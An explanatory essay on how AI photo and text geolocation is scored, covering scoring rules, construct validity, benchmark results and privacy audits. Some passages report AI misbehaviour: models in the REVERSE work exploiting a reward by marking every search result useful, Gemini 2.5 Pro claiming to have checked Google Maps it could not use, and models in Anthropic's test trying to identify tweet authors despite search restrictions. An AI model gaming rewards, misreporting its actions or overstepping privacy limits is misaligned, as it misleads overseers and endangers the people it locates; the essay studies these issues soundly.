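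*REVERSE* (Li, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards its model according to the five customary thresholds, with less for each wider circle and nothing beyond 2,500 km. This can favour hedging. In the two-place example, a pin at the midpoint is certain to be within 2,500 km of the right place, while a pin on A is exactly right 60 per cent of the time. The midpoint earns more on average if the reward for the widest circle is more than 60 per cent of the full reward.

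The two rewards also differ in how much they encourage precision. Reducing an error from 25 km to 1 km adds less than 0.02 to Geo-R's reward, but raises the threshold reward by a whole step. We might therefore expect REVERSE to do better at short distances, and it does on the Im2GPS3k photographs.

| Share of pins within | 1 km | 25 km | 200 km | 750 km | 2,500 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geo-R | 18.1% | 41.5% | 58.3% | 75.3% | 86.4% |
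| REVERSE, coordinates only | 18.1% | 42.5% | 57.6% | 74.8% | 85.9% |
| REVERSE, after imitating tool use | 20.0% | 43.7% | 53.9% | 66.6% | 77.3% |
| REVERSE, after reward training | 22.5% | 48.3% | 59.3% | 73.5% | 84.8% |

But the intermediate stages suggest a different explanation. REVERSE lost accuracy at long distances when it learned to use search tools, before reward training began. At that stage, almost a tenth of its attempts produced no usable coordinates. Reward training then improved all five figures. The systems also differ in size, and Geo-R has no search tools. Someone would have to train the same model with each reward to find out how much the reward's shape matters.

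Li and colleagues also describe models learning to exploit a reward. Their system has to mark which search results are useful evidence. If the reward for this can't be negative, as with accuracy or the F1 score, models quickly learn to mark every result as useful. They switched to the Matthews correlation coefficient, which runs from −1 to 1 and is zero for a model that marks everything. When they left this reward out, accuracy at 25 km fell from 45.4 to 43.6 per cent in a shorter training run.

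### Should the estimator know the rule?

Gneiting's case for disclosing the scoring rule applies to models as much as to human forecasters, because if the rule is secret, the ranking partly reflects lucky guesses about how answers are graded.

However, disclosing the rule makes the test partly one of strategy. Suppose the examiner announces that answers will be scored by absolute percentage error, which favours low answers. An expert on piano tuners whose beliefs have a log standard deviation of 0.8 still reports the median and has an expected error of 79 per cent. An estimator who knows less, with a log standard deviation of 1 as in the lognormal example, uses the rule to advantage and reports 368 instead of 1,000. This estimator's expected error is 68 per cent, which is lower than the expert's.

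Another argument against telling the model the scoring rule is that people who ask where a photograph was taken don't usually supply one. A test without the rule is closer to normal use, where the answer depends partly on what the model assumes the question is for. This is a good reason to test models without the rule as well, but the results will reflect those assumptions as well as the model's knowledge.

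Many tests fall between telling the model the rule and hiding it. The original prompt that Fortuna and Bertalanič used asks for the "best order-of-magnitude estimate", which suggests that ratios matter but not whether to report a mean or a median. GeoVista's system prompt describes the tools and doesn't mention points, but the model had already been trained with the reward on 12,000 examples. Leaving the rule out of the prompt doesn't hide it from a model trained on it. When such a model is compared with a general one on city accuracy, only the first has been trained for that kind of scoring.

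An examiner who wants to measure knowledge can avoid most of the problem by naming the summary they want, as Gneiting also suggests. They can also ask every estimator for a full distribution and have the same program calculate the optimal reports. To test whether a model can act sensibly on a stated penalty, the examiner has to disclose the rule, and the test should then measure strategic skill as well. Models have often responded badly to stated penalties for wrong answers, so an examiner shouldn't assume that they can use a distance formula.

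### Measuring the gap

An examiner can estimate how much a model loses through its decision rule by scoring three reports for each question: the model's answer without being told the scoring rule, its answer after being told, and the optimal report calculated from its samples. The difference between the first two scores is what the model gains from knowing the scoring rule, and the difference between the last two is what it could still gain from a better decision rule, if the samples represent its beliefs.

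An examiner can partly test whether a model fits its answers to the metric without knowing the true answers. Suppose the model with the five piano-tuner estimates is told that the metric is absolute percentage error and answers 50. Based on its own samples, its expected error is 52 per cent, which is 13 percentage points more than the 39 per cent it could have expected by answering 30. The examiner should choose the optimal answer with one set of samples and calculate the gap with another, because an answer fitted to five samples will look better on those five than on new ones.

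Comparing both sets of reports with the true answers shows whether the gap matters. If the calculated reports also score better against the truth over many questions, the model had useful information that its own answers didn't use. If they don't, the samples were probably a poor guide to the probabilities it should have assigned, as they were for the small models on Fermi questions.

The samples should come from a prompt that doesn't mention the rule. Otherwise, if the model lowers its answers to suit percentage error, the examiner would lower them a second time. For short answers, the examiner can also use the probability the model assigns to each option, as Epstein and colleagues did with GPT-4o-mini.

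## Does a good score show the ability it is named after?

Even a system that always gives the optimal report may score well for reasons other than geographical knowledge. It may have seen the test photographs during training, or the test may consist mainly of places that tourists photograph. A high GeoScore shows only that the system's pins were close on one set of images. Construct validity is the degree to which that result supports the further claim that the system is good at geolocation. A construct is the trait or ability that a test is meant to measure. Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for traits such as personality, which nobody can measure directly.

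A score's validity depends on the claim it is used to support as well as on the test. A score on Street View scenes may be good evidence that a model can recognise countries from their roads, but poor evidence that it can work out where someone took a holiday photo.

### Kinds of evidence

Content validity means that the questions cover the whole ability. A test built from Street View scenes leaves out hotel rooms, footpaths and most beaches, along with every country that Google's cars have not visited. A model could score well on it and still fail to locate a photograph taken away from a road.

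A test has convergent validity if its scores agree with those from other tests of the same ability. For example, models that are good at locating Flickr photographs should also be good at locating street-level scenes. Agreement is weaker evidence when the tests share a flaw. Im2GPS3k and YFCC4k both consist of Flickr photographs, so a model that has learned where Flickr users travel will do well on both.

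Discriminant validity requires a test's scores to agree less with tests of other abilities than with tests of the same ability. If a geolocation test ranked models in the same order as a test of reading blurred text, it might mostly be measuring how well the models read signs.

To assess criterion validity, researchers compare scores with an outcome that matters outside the test. For a model that helps journalists check photographs, the outcome could be how often journalists using it identify the right location. This comparison gives the most direct evidence for a practical claim, but the outcome data are expensive to collect.

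### How often do benchmark designers check?

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. A keyword search and screening by a small language model narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 522, from which 29 experts chose the final set. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was said to measure, the tasks it used, how it scored answers, and what its authors concluded.

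Of the papers, 78 per cent defined the ability they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. About a third compared the benchmark with similar ones, and about a third included a human baseline. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 16 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. At least 81 per cent of the benchmarks scored some answers by exact match, while 21 per cent gave partial credit for near misses. The review is therefore more informative about questions with one right answer than about estimation.

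Fifty-three per cent of the papers offered some evidence of construct validity. That figure is generous, because it includes papers whose authors only suggested that their design captured users' needs better. It is also approximate, because most papers had one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same 46 papers, they agreed only moderately (0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

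The review's worked example is GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Bean and colleagues consider it a generally valid test of school mathematics. However, models do markedly worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because the original questions leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues are more cautious about treating the scores as evidence of general logical reasoning.

### Can statistics find the ability behind the scores?

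One of the review's authors has tried to test convergent and discriminant validity numerically. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, analysed the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 sets of puzzles, which covered such things as dates, sarcasm and shapes. The starting point is a standard model from psychology,

x = Lf + e.

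Here x is the list of one model's 19 scores, and f is a shorter list of its hidden abilities. The table L gives the weight of each ability in each score, and e contains errors specific to each set of puzzles. If two sets measure the same ability, both should have a large weight for it, and an unrelated set should have a small one.

Larger models tend to do better at almost everything, so two tests can agree without measuring the same ability. If two tests each have a correlation of 0.7 with model size but are otherwise unrelated, they will have a correlation of 0.49 with each other. In the standard statistical model of Kearns's data, one ability accounted for 72 per cent of the shared variation and rose with model size. Kearns suspected that this ability largely reflected model size, and built a new version of the statistical model in which hidden abilities depend partly on size. In that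 version, the two largest abilities accounted for 41 and 36 per cent.

Kearns takes this as a sign that the single dominant ability appeared only because the earlier version left out size. But the new version also models scores as rising along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same split, 41 and 37 per cent, so the curve probably explains most of the change.

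Kearns also used the abilities estimated from 18 sets of puzzles to predict the strongest models' scores on the nineteenth. The average squared error was 1.16 for the new method, 1.47 for an existing method, and 3.56 for a prediction from model size alone. The difference between the new and existing methods was not statistically significant, and about 70 per cent of that difference came from one set of puzzles about sequences of events.

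A similar analysis of geolocation would need many models' scores on several location tests and on tests of related skills such as reading signs. It could show which scores rise and fall together, but someone would still have to decide what the shared ability is.

### Anthropic's photograph test

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) includes two geolocation tests, one with photographs and one with text. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted to know whether AI could help someone find a person from scraps of information.

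The first test used 6,000 geotagged photographs from Flickr. Anthropic removed images it considered impossible to locate, such as extreme close-ups and computer-drawn art, and balanced the rest by continent. The models received each photograph without its location data and could not search the web. The table gives results for four Claude models and Kimi K3, a Chinese model with publicly available weights.

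| Model | Median error | Within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% |

Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 tie on median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km. If both models saw all 6,000 photographs, that gap is about 11 standard errors, far too large to be chance. The two models are therefore not equally good at geolocation for someone who needs a precise location.

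Kimi K3 may recognise more individual places, or it may remember more of the photographs. Memorisation would show up most clearly at short distances. Suppose a model has memorised 10 per cent of the photographs and can place 15 per cent of the others within 1 km. Its measured share within 1 km would be 23.5 per cent, more than one and a half times its share on the photographs it had not memorised. Its median error would change less, falling from the 50th to about the 44th percentile of its errors on those photographs.

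Anthropic checked for memorisation with photographs taken after the models' training data ended, and says that the results had a similar distribution. That is good evidence that memorisation isn't the main explanation, if the new photographs were about as difficult as the old ones. But Anthropic gives no figures for this check, so readers can't tell whether the share within 1 km fell. The check also doesn't show whether a model worked out a location or recognised a landmark from other photographs, though for most purposes this doesn't matter, since recognising landmarks is part of knowing geography.

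The other precautions guard against simpler explanations for a good score. Without search tools or location data, a model can't look up the answer. Because the photographs are balanced by continent, guessing the places Flickr users visit most often helps a model less.

Anthropic thinks the Mythos models did better because they have more world knowledge and better vision. Its example is a photograph of a pub called the Stags Head. Mythos 5 correctly placed it in Cape Town, while a better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled Sonnet 5, which chose Wellington, and Opus 5, which chose Melbourne. The example fits Anthropic's explanation, but a single photograph can't show how much of the overall improvement comes from knowledge and vision.

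### Are the models better than people?

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photographs. No person tried to locate Anthropic's 6,000 photographs, so the human figures come from 458 GeoGuessr duels that Haas and colleagues analysed. The median error was 151 km in the Champion Division (the top 0.01 per cent of players), 174 km in the Master Division and 1,714 km in the Gold Division.

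The players could look around and move within Street View scenes, which gave them more information than a single still image and makes the models' lower errors more impressive. But the images also differed in kind, and nobody knows which kind is easier. Suppose 40 per cent of the Flickr photographs showed landmarks a Champion would recognise at once, and the rest were as hard as Street View. The Champion's median error on the whole set would then be about the 17th percentile of their Street View errors, which could be far below 151 km. If the photographs instead included many beaches and interiors, the Champion's median error could be far above 151 km.

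Some of the players' skill is also specific to Street View and does not help with a tourist's photograph. In *GeoRC*, Talreja, Diao and colleagues (2026) asked three expert players to write down the clues they used. The experts cited features of Street View itself, such as the camera car or the image quality, more often than they cited language.

GeoRC is a closer comparison because the people and the models saw scenes from the same collection. The experts named the right country 90.0, 96.7 and 97.3 per cent of the time, compared with 91.2 per cent for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Talreja and colleagues conclude that people are still slightly ahead, but add that this probably depends on how the test is set up. The experts sometimes used a compass that the models didn't have. The models were also older than those Anthropic tested, and naming a country is a coarser task than placing a pin,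 so the two results are compatible. Showing that a model is superhuman at locating Flickr photographs would require testing strong players on the same photographs.

### Anthropic's text test

In Anthropic's other test, models had to work out where people lived from their tweets in GeoText, a public collection of geotagged tweets from 2010. Anthropic defined a user's home as the centre of the small cluster of points from which they sent the most tweets. It kept the 1,697 users in the test portion who had such a cluster and gave the models a week of each user's tweets. The models could use a restricted search tool.

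Mythos Preview had the lowest median error, at 20.1 km, followed by Mythos 5 (20.9 km), Opus 5 (21.7 km), Kimi K3 (26.4 km), GLM 5.2 (31.0 km) and Sonnet 5 (31.3 km). Many of the users lived in New York, so Anthropic also calculated the error from answering "New York City" every time. It was 727 km, so the models can't have done well just by naming the most common place.

It doesn't rule out the slightly better strategy of identifying the city from a clue such as a sports team and answering with the city's centre. In a large American city, that could easily produce a median error of 20 or 30 km. This strategy would also help explain why the six models' results are so close together, since a model that identifies the right city can improve little more unless it also finds the neighbourhood. The median is therefore better evidence that models can identify someone's city than that they can find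 the person's home.

Models might also have memorised the dataset, which had been public for 16 years. To check, Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users and asked where those users lived. The median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York for this group. The models had evidently not learned to connect the pseudonyms with places, but they might still have recalled a location from the text of a post, which this check can't detect.

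A monitor also blocked any search that contained a pseudonym or a run of words copied from a post, and the logs contained no attempts to find the dataset. These measures make it unlikely that models found the answers online, but they don't address answers memorized during training. Uneven use of the search tool also complicates comparisons between models. The Claude models searched for more than 99 per cent of users and Kimi K3 for only 57 per cent, so Kimi K3's higher error may partly result from searching less often.

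The closest placements give the clearest view of what the models were doing. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 users, 8 per cent of the total, within 1 km of home. Anthropic sorted these users by what gave them away:

| What gave the user away | Users |
|---|---|
| Named places, such as a dormitory, a street or a postcode | 95 |
| Indirect clues, such as dialect, transit lines or local events | 17 |
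| Mostly luck: the model named a city centre and the user lived nearby | 23 |

A model that always answers with the city centre will be right about the same people every time, so repeating the test would not reveal these lucky guesses. Excluding them lowers the share of users placed within 1 km from 8.0 to 6.6 per cent. Most of the users in that 6.6 per cent had more or less stated where they were. Models that can find such people are still a threat to privacy, but only 17 cases show the subtler skill of inferring an exact location from the way someone writes.

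The scores may also understate what the models can do. Anthropic restricted searches to protect the users' privacy, and it suspects that models would be more accurate with open web access and permission to identify people. Models regularly tried to identify users anyway. When one user named a grandmother they were mourning, two models searched for the surname in family records. They found the right metropolitan area for the family, but their answers were about 90 km from the user's home.

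### Right answers with bad explanations

GeoRC tests whether models give good explanations of how they identified a country. When the country is right, such an explanation looks like evidence that the model has the ability. Three experts, including the 2025 GeoGuessr world champion, wrote 800 explanations for 500 scenes. A language model then checked each point in a model's explanation against the expert's explanation, and each point in the expert's against the model's. The results combine into a score from 0 to 100.

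When two experts explained the same scene, their explanations had an average agreement score of only 57, because they often noticed different things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues told a language model the location without showing it the scene and had it invent an explanation, which scored 18. Four smaller open models scored between 22 and 29, not much above this baseline, although they named the right country 58 to 69 per cent of the time.

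In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly placed a scene in Ukraine but claimed to have confirmed the exact spot on Google Maps, which it couldn't use. In other cases, models described signs that weren't there, or treated a roadside post found in several countries as proof of a single country. They also missed small details that experts relied on, such as distant snow poles.

This doesn't show that the correct answers were lucky, because a model's explanation is a separate piece of text that may leave out whatever led to the answer. Among the larger models, better explanations didn't go with better answers. GPT-4.1 had the highest explanation score but named the right country only 78 per cent of the time, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 40 for its explanations and was right 90 per cent of the time. So an accurate model may be unable to give reasons that someone else can check, and an investigator who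 needs such reasons is relying on an ability that accuracy doesn't measure.

### When the user supplies the answer

People who ask where a photograph was taken often say something like "I took this near the station". *GEOCONTEXT* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested how five models use such hints at 109 sites in 30 cities. Each hint named a real place between 0.5 and 6 km from the site, so it was true but imprecise. An answer counted as correct if it was less than 1 km from the site and more specific than the city.

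The models named the hinted place in about a quarter of their answers. They did so almost as often when it was 3 to 6 km from the true location (24.6 per cent) as when it was within 1.5 km (27.4 per cent). At the sites that models mostly failed to locate without a hint, the typical answer was about as far from the true location as the hint was, as it would be if the model had repeated the hint.

A model can appear skilled at estimation by repeating a hint from the user. Claude Haiku 4.5 was correct 19 percentage points more often with hints from the group nearest the true answer than with no hint, and some of those hints were close enough to count as correct themselves. A test that included them would give the model credit for what the user knew. Gemini 3.6 Flash, however, was correct about 4 points less often with a nearby hint than without one.

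Telling the models that the hint might be wrong raised accuracy by 4 points where the image was informative and made no clear difference elsewhere. Zhang and Wang also had three of the models fill in a checklist of visual evidence, based on the GeoRC categories, before answering, but their accuracy barely changed. This is another reason not to assume that a list of visible clues shows how a model reached its answer.

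Another of Zhang and Wang's tests includes a control that any geolocation benchmark could copy. They showed models a photograph and asked whether it was taken within 150 metres of a named place. The models wrongly accepted 37.7 per cent of the false claims. That figure fell to 5.0 per cent when they replaced the photograph with one from another continent, and to zero when they used a plain grey image. The models were therefore using the photograph and not just judging whether the name sounded plausible. Claude Haiku 4.5 was a partial exception, since it still accepted 18 per cent of the claims with the photograph from another continent.

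Rejecting a photograph from the wrong continent is easy, however, and the control doesn't show that models can judge a distance of 150 metres. To measure that, Zhang and Wang used a statistic called d′,

d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of true claims accepted, F is the share of false claims accepted, and z converts a share into the corresponding point on a standard normal curve. A model that says yes equally often to true and false claims has a d′ of zero. When the named place was 150 to 300 metres away, the combined d′ was only 0.33, which corresponds to accepting about 70 per cent of true claims and 58 per cent of false ones.

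The share of true claims a model accepts would be misleading by itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 79 per cent of the true claims and Claude Opus 5 only 47 per cent, but Haiku also accepted 61 per cent of the false claims, against 13 per cent for Opus. Opus was better at telling true claims from false ones at every distance.

### What happens when someone removes the impossible photographs?

Removing photographs that nobody could locate makes the score less dependent on luck, but it also changes the ability that the test measures. The test then measures how well a system locates photographs that someone has already judged to be locatable. When the other photographs are included, a system also gains from knowing where people usually take pictures and, if the rules allow it to decline, from recognising when it can't tell. A police officer who receives an unsorted folder of images needs this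 broader ability.

Impossible photographs can greatly increase a model's median error. Suppose its errors on locatable photographs have a lognormal distribution with a median of 40 km and a log standard deviation of 2. Suppose also that impossible photographs make up 35 per cent of the test, the share that Astruc and colleagues found in Im2GPS3k, and that the model misses them all by a long way. The median for the whole test is then the 77th percentile of the errors on the locatable photographs, about 174 km. Removing the impossible photographs would cut the median error by more than three quarters without any change to the model. Anthropic's medians therefore can't be compared directly with those on unfiltered Flickr photographs.

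The result also depends on who removes the images. Zhang and Wang had a person and a vision model independently check 429 candidate images. The person rejected 65 images that the model had accepted, mainly because nothing in them identified a location. The model had checked qualities such as sharpness and lighting, so a sharp, well-lit photograph of a blank wall would pass. The two agreed on 80 per cent of the images, which is only slightly more than expected by chance, given how many images each accepted.

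People also differ in which photographs they can locate. One GeoRC expert recognised Norway by the long dashes at the edge of the road. Someone without that knowledge might discard the photograph as impossible to locate, and if many such photographs are discarded, the test loses the questions that best separate experts from everyone else. Removing photographs because current models fail on them would be worse, since it would raise the models' scores by definition.

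Some photographs do need to be excluded because they give the answer away. Nine of the 429 candidates had GPS coordinates printed on them by a vehicle's camera, so a model could locate them just by reading. The person excluded eight of these, and the ninth passed both checks but happened not to be drawn for the test.

Anthropic's text test has a similar filter, which excluded 198 of the 1,895 users in the test portion of GeoText because they had no clear home cluster. The results therefore apply to people who post mostly from one place, and give little indication of how easily a model could find someone who travels constantly.

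### Is it enough that the score predicts success?

Someone who wants to use a model may not care how it works. If the models with the highest scores also find the most missing hikers, a rescue team can choose by score, whether a model recognises rock formations or has memorised other people's photographs of the same valley. Anthropic's text test partly supports this view. Most of the users placed within 1 km had named their dormitory or street, but this makes little difference when judging the risk to privacy, because a stalker could find them just as well.

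Kearns's results offer some support too. He compared his method with an existing one, which finds the combinations of scores that explain the most variation without separating abilities from the quirks of each test. The existing method predicted new scores far better than model size did, and nobody has shown that Kearns's more interpretable method predicts significantly better.

A score can predict success at a job only if the job resembles the test in the ways that matter, and knowing how a model reaches its answers helps to show which ways those are. Suppose 30 per cent of the scenes in a test contain a clue found only in Street View, such as the tape on the car's roof rack that identifies Ghana. Model A gets all of those right and 40 per cent of the others, for a total of 58 per cent. Model B ignores the clue and gets 55 per cent right everywhere. Model A is the better choice for playing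 GeoGuessr, but on tourists' photographs, which never contain the clue, Model A would get 40 per cent right and Model B would still get 55 per cent.

A model that relies on memorised photographs fails in the same way when the photographs are new. A user could discover this without studying how the models work, by testing both on a sample of the photographs they expect to receive. This test provides criterion evidence, which may be all the user needs for a fixed job with known answers. Such evidence is harder to get when the correct locations are unknown, when the job keeps changing, or when a developer wants to know what a model could do when other people use it. In those cases, anyone relying on a benchmark score needs some idea of why the model scored well.

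## How should a metric be matched to the behaviour one wants?

Choosing a metric should start with how people will use the estimate. A photograph's location can help a stalker find a house, an archivist file a print, or a player win a round of a game, and a 5 km error matters differently in each case. Many benchmarks instead reuse a metric from earlier papers. This keeps results comparable, but the metric may suit a purpose that no longer applies.

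A better procedure has six steps:

1. Name the decision that the estimate serves. Without one, nobody can say whether a 5 km error is large.
2. Write down what each error costs, in minutes, money or harm. Rough figures are enough to show which errors matter most.
3. Find the optimal report under the candidate metric, and ask whether it is the answer you would want. Developers who select systems by the metric will push them towards that report.
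4. Score some baseline strategies, such as a constant guess, the city centre, a compromise between plausible places, and declining to answer. If one of them does well, the metric rewards something other than the intended skill.
5. Fix and publish the rule before seeing any results, including how it treats missing answers. Otherwise, someone can pick the metric that favours their own system.
6. Report the share of answers within every distance, with its uncertainty, so that people with other purposes can calculate their own scores.

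People often choose a metric without considering the costs of different errors, which can lead them to select a costlier model. *Cost-Sensitive Evaluation for Binary Classifiers* (2025) used various metrics to choose between models for yes-or-no decisions in four scenarios, which differed in how rare positive cases were and which type of error cost more. Selecting by most of the metrics led to a needlessly costly model in at least one scenario.

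A metric implies assumptions about how harmful each kind of error is, even if nobody writes them down. In *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026) work out these assumptions for yes-or-no decisions. Accuracy is the right metric only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. The Brier score gives equal weight to every possible split of the harm between the two errors. The logarithmic score gives the most weight to cases in which one kind of error does almost no harm.

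GeoScore has a similar interpretation. With L = 1,492.7 km,

GeoScore = 5000 · ∫₀^∞ 1[d ≤ r] · (1/L) · e^(−r/L) dr,

where the bracket equals 1 if the pin is within r of the truth and 0 otherwise. An average GeoScore is therefore a weighted average of threshold accuracies at every possible radius. Radii under 25 km get 1.7 per cent of the weight, and radii over 750 km get 60 per cent. Anyone who adopts GeoScore accepts those weights.

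### One photograph, three best answers

Suppose an estimator gives a photograph a 30 per cent chance of showing one particular street in Lima. It gives 18 per cent each to spots in Perth and Sydney, and 17 per cent each to spots in Copenhagen and Malmö, which are less than 30 km apart. This artificial example shows how far the best answers can differ under different metrics.

A privacy auditor wants to know whether a stranger could find the place, so the best pin is the street in Lima. An archivist who files photographs by country should choose Australia, which has a probability of 36 per cent. A GeoGuessr player should choose Copenhagen, even though Denmark has a probability of only 17 per cent, because the expected GeoScore there is about 1,685, compared with 1,500 for Lima and 1,000 for Sydney.

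| | Privacy audit | Archive | Game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | whether a photograph is safe to publish | which country's folder to use | where to click |
| Costly error | underestimating what a stalker could find | a photograph in the wrong folder | a distant pin |
| Best answer here | the street in Lima | Australia | Copenhagen |
| Main metric | share located within a small radius | staff time per photograph | GeoScore |
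| Useful baseline | the city centre | checking everything by hand | one fixed pin |

### Privacy depends on the last few kilometres

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) argue that the risk to privacy isn't linear in distance. Finding someone's street may reveal where they live, while finding their region usually reveals little of practical use. They tested models on 525 outdoor photographs without famous landmarks and report threshold accuracy, which they call "leakage", at the five customary radii.

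Their results show why the radii need different weights. The table compares GPT-5-mini with and without web search. The last two rows are averages of the published figures, one weighting all five radii equally and the other giving 90 per cent of the weight to 1 km and 10 per cent to 25 km, as an auditor might.

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Within 1 km | 7.6% | 11.0% |
| Within 25 km | 39.2% | 37.5% |
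| Within 200 km | 53.5% | 53.9% |
| Within 750 km | 70.7% | 69.1% |
| Within 2,500 km | 86.3% | 83.4% |
| Equal weights | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Privacy weights | 10.8 | 13.7 |

Web search appears to make the model slightly less dangerous under equal weights, but about a quarter more dangerous under the auditor's weights. The gain of 18 photographs within 1 km is suggestive but not conclusive, since it is 1.9 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent.

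Shi and colleagues also report GeoScore, which can make a useful defence look weak. Their defence edits small clues in a photograph, such as a road sign, so that they point to a false location. When an open model, Qwen3-VL, planned the edits, the share of photographs that Gemini 3 Flash placed within 1 km (street level) fell from 25.7 to 9.3 per cent, and the median error rose from 9 to 229 km. The median GeoScore fell from 4,968 to 4,276, a drop of only 14 per cent, while the share placed within 1 km fell by almost two thirds.

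The customary radii weren't designed for privacy either. In a city with 10,000 residents per square kilometre, about 31,000 people live within 1 km of any point, while a circle of the same size in the countryside may contain a single farmhouse. An auditor with population data could instead count how many people live closer to the pin than the photographer does. A smaller radius, such as 100 metres, would also help if the photographs' recorded coordinates are that accurate.

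An audit should measure what a determined attacker could do, so the auditor should tell the model that only close pins count. An attacker can also check several places, and Shi and colleagues found that attacks returning multiple candidates recovered some of the accuracy that a defence had removed. The auditor should report refusals separately, because an attacker can try another model.

Baselines are also useful for testing defences. A defence judged only by leakage could get the top score by replacing every photograph with a grey rectangle, so Shi and colleagues also measure how closely the edited photographs resemble the originals.

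### An accurate model can waste an archivist's time

The archive files photographs by country, so distance is the wrong measure. A pin 900 km from the true location does no harm if it is in the right country, but one 5 km across a border puts the photograph in the wrong folder.

Suppose it takes an archivist two minutes to check a photograph by hand, and 20 minutes to find and refile one that was put in the wrong folder. The system should then file a photograph by itself only if it is more than 90 per cent sure of the country. For 1,000 photographs, the costs might be:

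| Strategy | Staff time |
|---|---|
| Check every photograph by hand | 33 hours |
| Model files everything, 85% correctly | 50 hours |
| File everything under the commonest country, which has 88% of the photographs | 40 hours |
| Model files 700 photographs, 97% correctly, and refers 300 | 17 hours |

Here, a model that is right 85 per cent of the time is worse than a constant guess or no model at all. The last system saves half the work because it refers the right photographs. Its accuracy on the photographs it files is not enough to show this, since a system that filed only ten easy photographs could have perfect accuracy and save almost no time.

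*Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026) uses a similar measure. Its main metric is the value of the final decision minus the cost of reading the documents. The paper uses other measures to help explain the result and a simple stopping rule as a baseline.

A game's designer decides what the score should reward. GeoScore gives beginners some credit for finding the right part of the world and never rewards a pin in the ocean between two equally plausible places. On a world map, it separates experts poorly once they know the city, because reducing an error from 25 km to 1 km adds only 80 points. A designer who wants to test street-level skill should use a smaller map with a smaller distance scale.

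### What does an average of several metrics reward?

A composite score combines several metrics into one number. Xue, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *ERGeoBench*, use one to rank models on 2,207 street-view panoramas from large cities around the world. Their Geo-localization Score (GLS) runs from 0 to 100 and is the plain average of three parts:

- label accuracy, averaged over street, city and country;
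- the share of pins within a given radius, averaged over the five customary radii;
- 100 · (1 − ln(m + 1) / ln(20,038.5)), where m is the median error in kilometres.

Each label therefore carries one ninth of the weight, each radius one fifteenth, and the median one third. Being in the right city can raise all three parts, so the score counts much the same achievement several times. The researchers explain that the median is little affected by extreme errors and that the logarithm penalises short-range differences more strictly, but they don't justify the equal weights.

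The weights decide which model comes first. These are the results for two Google models that saw a single view of each scene:

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Right street | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Right city | 48.9% | 50.5% |
| Right country | 94.3% | 80.1% |
| Average over the five radii | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| Mean error | 260 km | 202 km |
| Median error | 8.1 km | 7.3 km |
| GLS | 65.9 | 65.5 |

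Gemini 3 Flash does better on everything except naming the country, yet has the lower GLS. The same happens when the models see the whole panorama. In the single-view test, the ranking would reverse if label accuracy were weighted below about 26 per cent and the rest were split equally between the other two parts.

The country result is suspicious. Gemini 3 Flash placed 81.7 per cent of its pins within 200 km of the true location but named the right country for only 80.1 per cent. Each of the other eight models scored higher on country than on the 200 km measure in all three of the benchmark's settings. Gemini 3 Flash may have written some country names in a form that the marking program didn't accept, in which case the ranking partly depends on spelling.

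A developer could also give up all street-level precision in a model's pins without lowering its GLS. The panoramas come from within 5 km of city centres, and Gemini 3 Flash named the right city for just over half of the single views. If it had always put its pin at the centre of the city it named, its median error would have been at most 5 km instead of 7.3 km, which would raise its GLS by at least 1.09 points. Even if none of its pins then fell within 1 km of the true location, it would lose only 1.00 point, assuming its results at the wider radii stayed the same.

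No set of penalties for errors on individual photographs can justify ranking models by GLS. If only the total penalty matters, the value of improving one pin doesn't depend on the other pins. Schneider and colleagues prove that a metric without this property can't always rank systems the way total penalties would. GLS lacks this property because it uses the median error. Moving a pin from 20 km to 10 km away doesn't change the score if the median is 7 km, but it can raise the score if the median is 15 km.

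Readers can also use published thresholds to find mistakes that don't show in the composite. In the panorama test, the small model Qwen2.5-7B placed 49.0 per cent of its pins within 750 km, so its median error must exceed 750 km, but the published median is 18 km. Xue and colleagues may have left unusable answers out of the median but counted them as misses elsewhere. If so, a model could raise its score by giving unusable answers to difficult scenes.

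Whatever the cause, the 18 km figure adds at least 12 points to Qwen2.5-7B's GLS, which puts it ahead of InternVL3-8B even though InternVL3-8B did better on all three labels and at all five radii.

A composite metric can be reasonable if its weights come from a decision. The archive's staff time combines wrong folders and manual checks, and an archivist can defend the weights by timing the work each one takes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Places*, avoid choosing weights by separately reporting label accuracy, distance error, the share of usable answers, and the cost of running each model.

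### What can geolocation borrow from medical imaging?

*Metrics Reloaded* (Maier-Hein, Reinke and colleagues, 2022), a paper from medical imaging research, sets out the most detailed procedure for choosing metrics. It starts with a "problem fingerprint", a list of the task properties that affect the choice, such as which errors are worse, how common each class is, and how reliable the reference answers are. Decision trees then lead from the fingerprint to a set of metrics. The final step covers how to apply them, for example how to average results when some patients have more images than others.

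One example from Maier-Hein and colleagues closely resembles the three uses of geolocation. Planning radiotherapy requires the exact outline of a tumour, while tracking cells mainly requires their centres. The same neural network could do both jobs, but each needs its own metric. They also warn against choosing a metric because it matches the training loss. The purpose should determine the metric, which can then guide the choice of loss.

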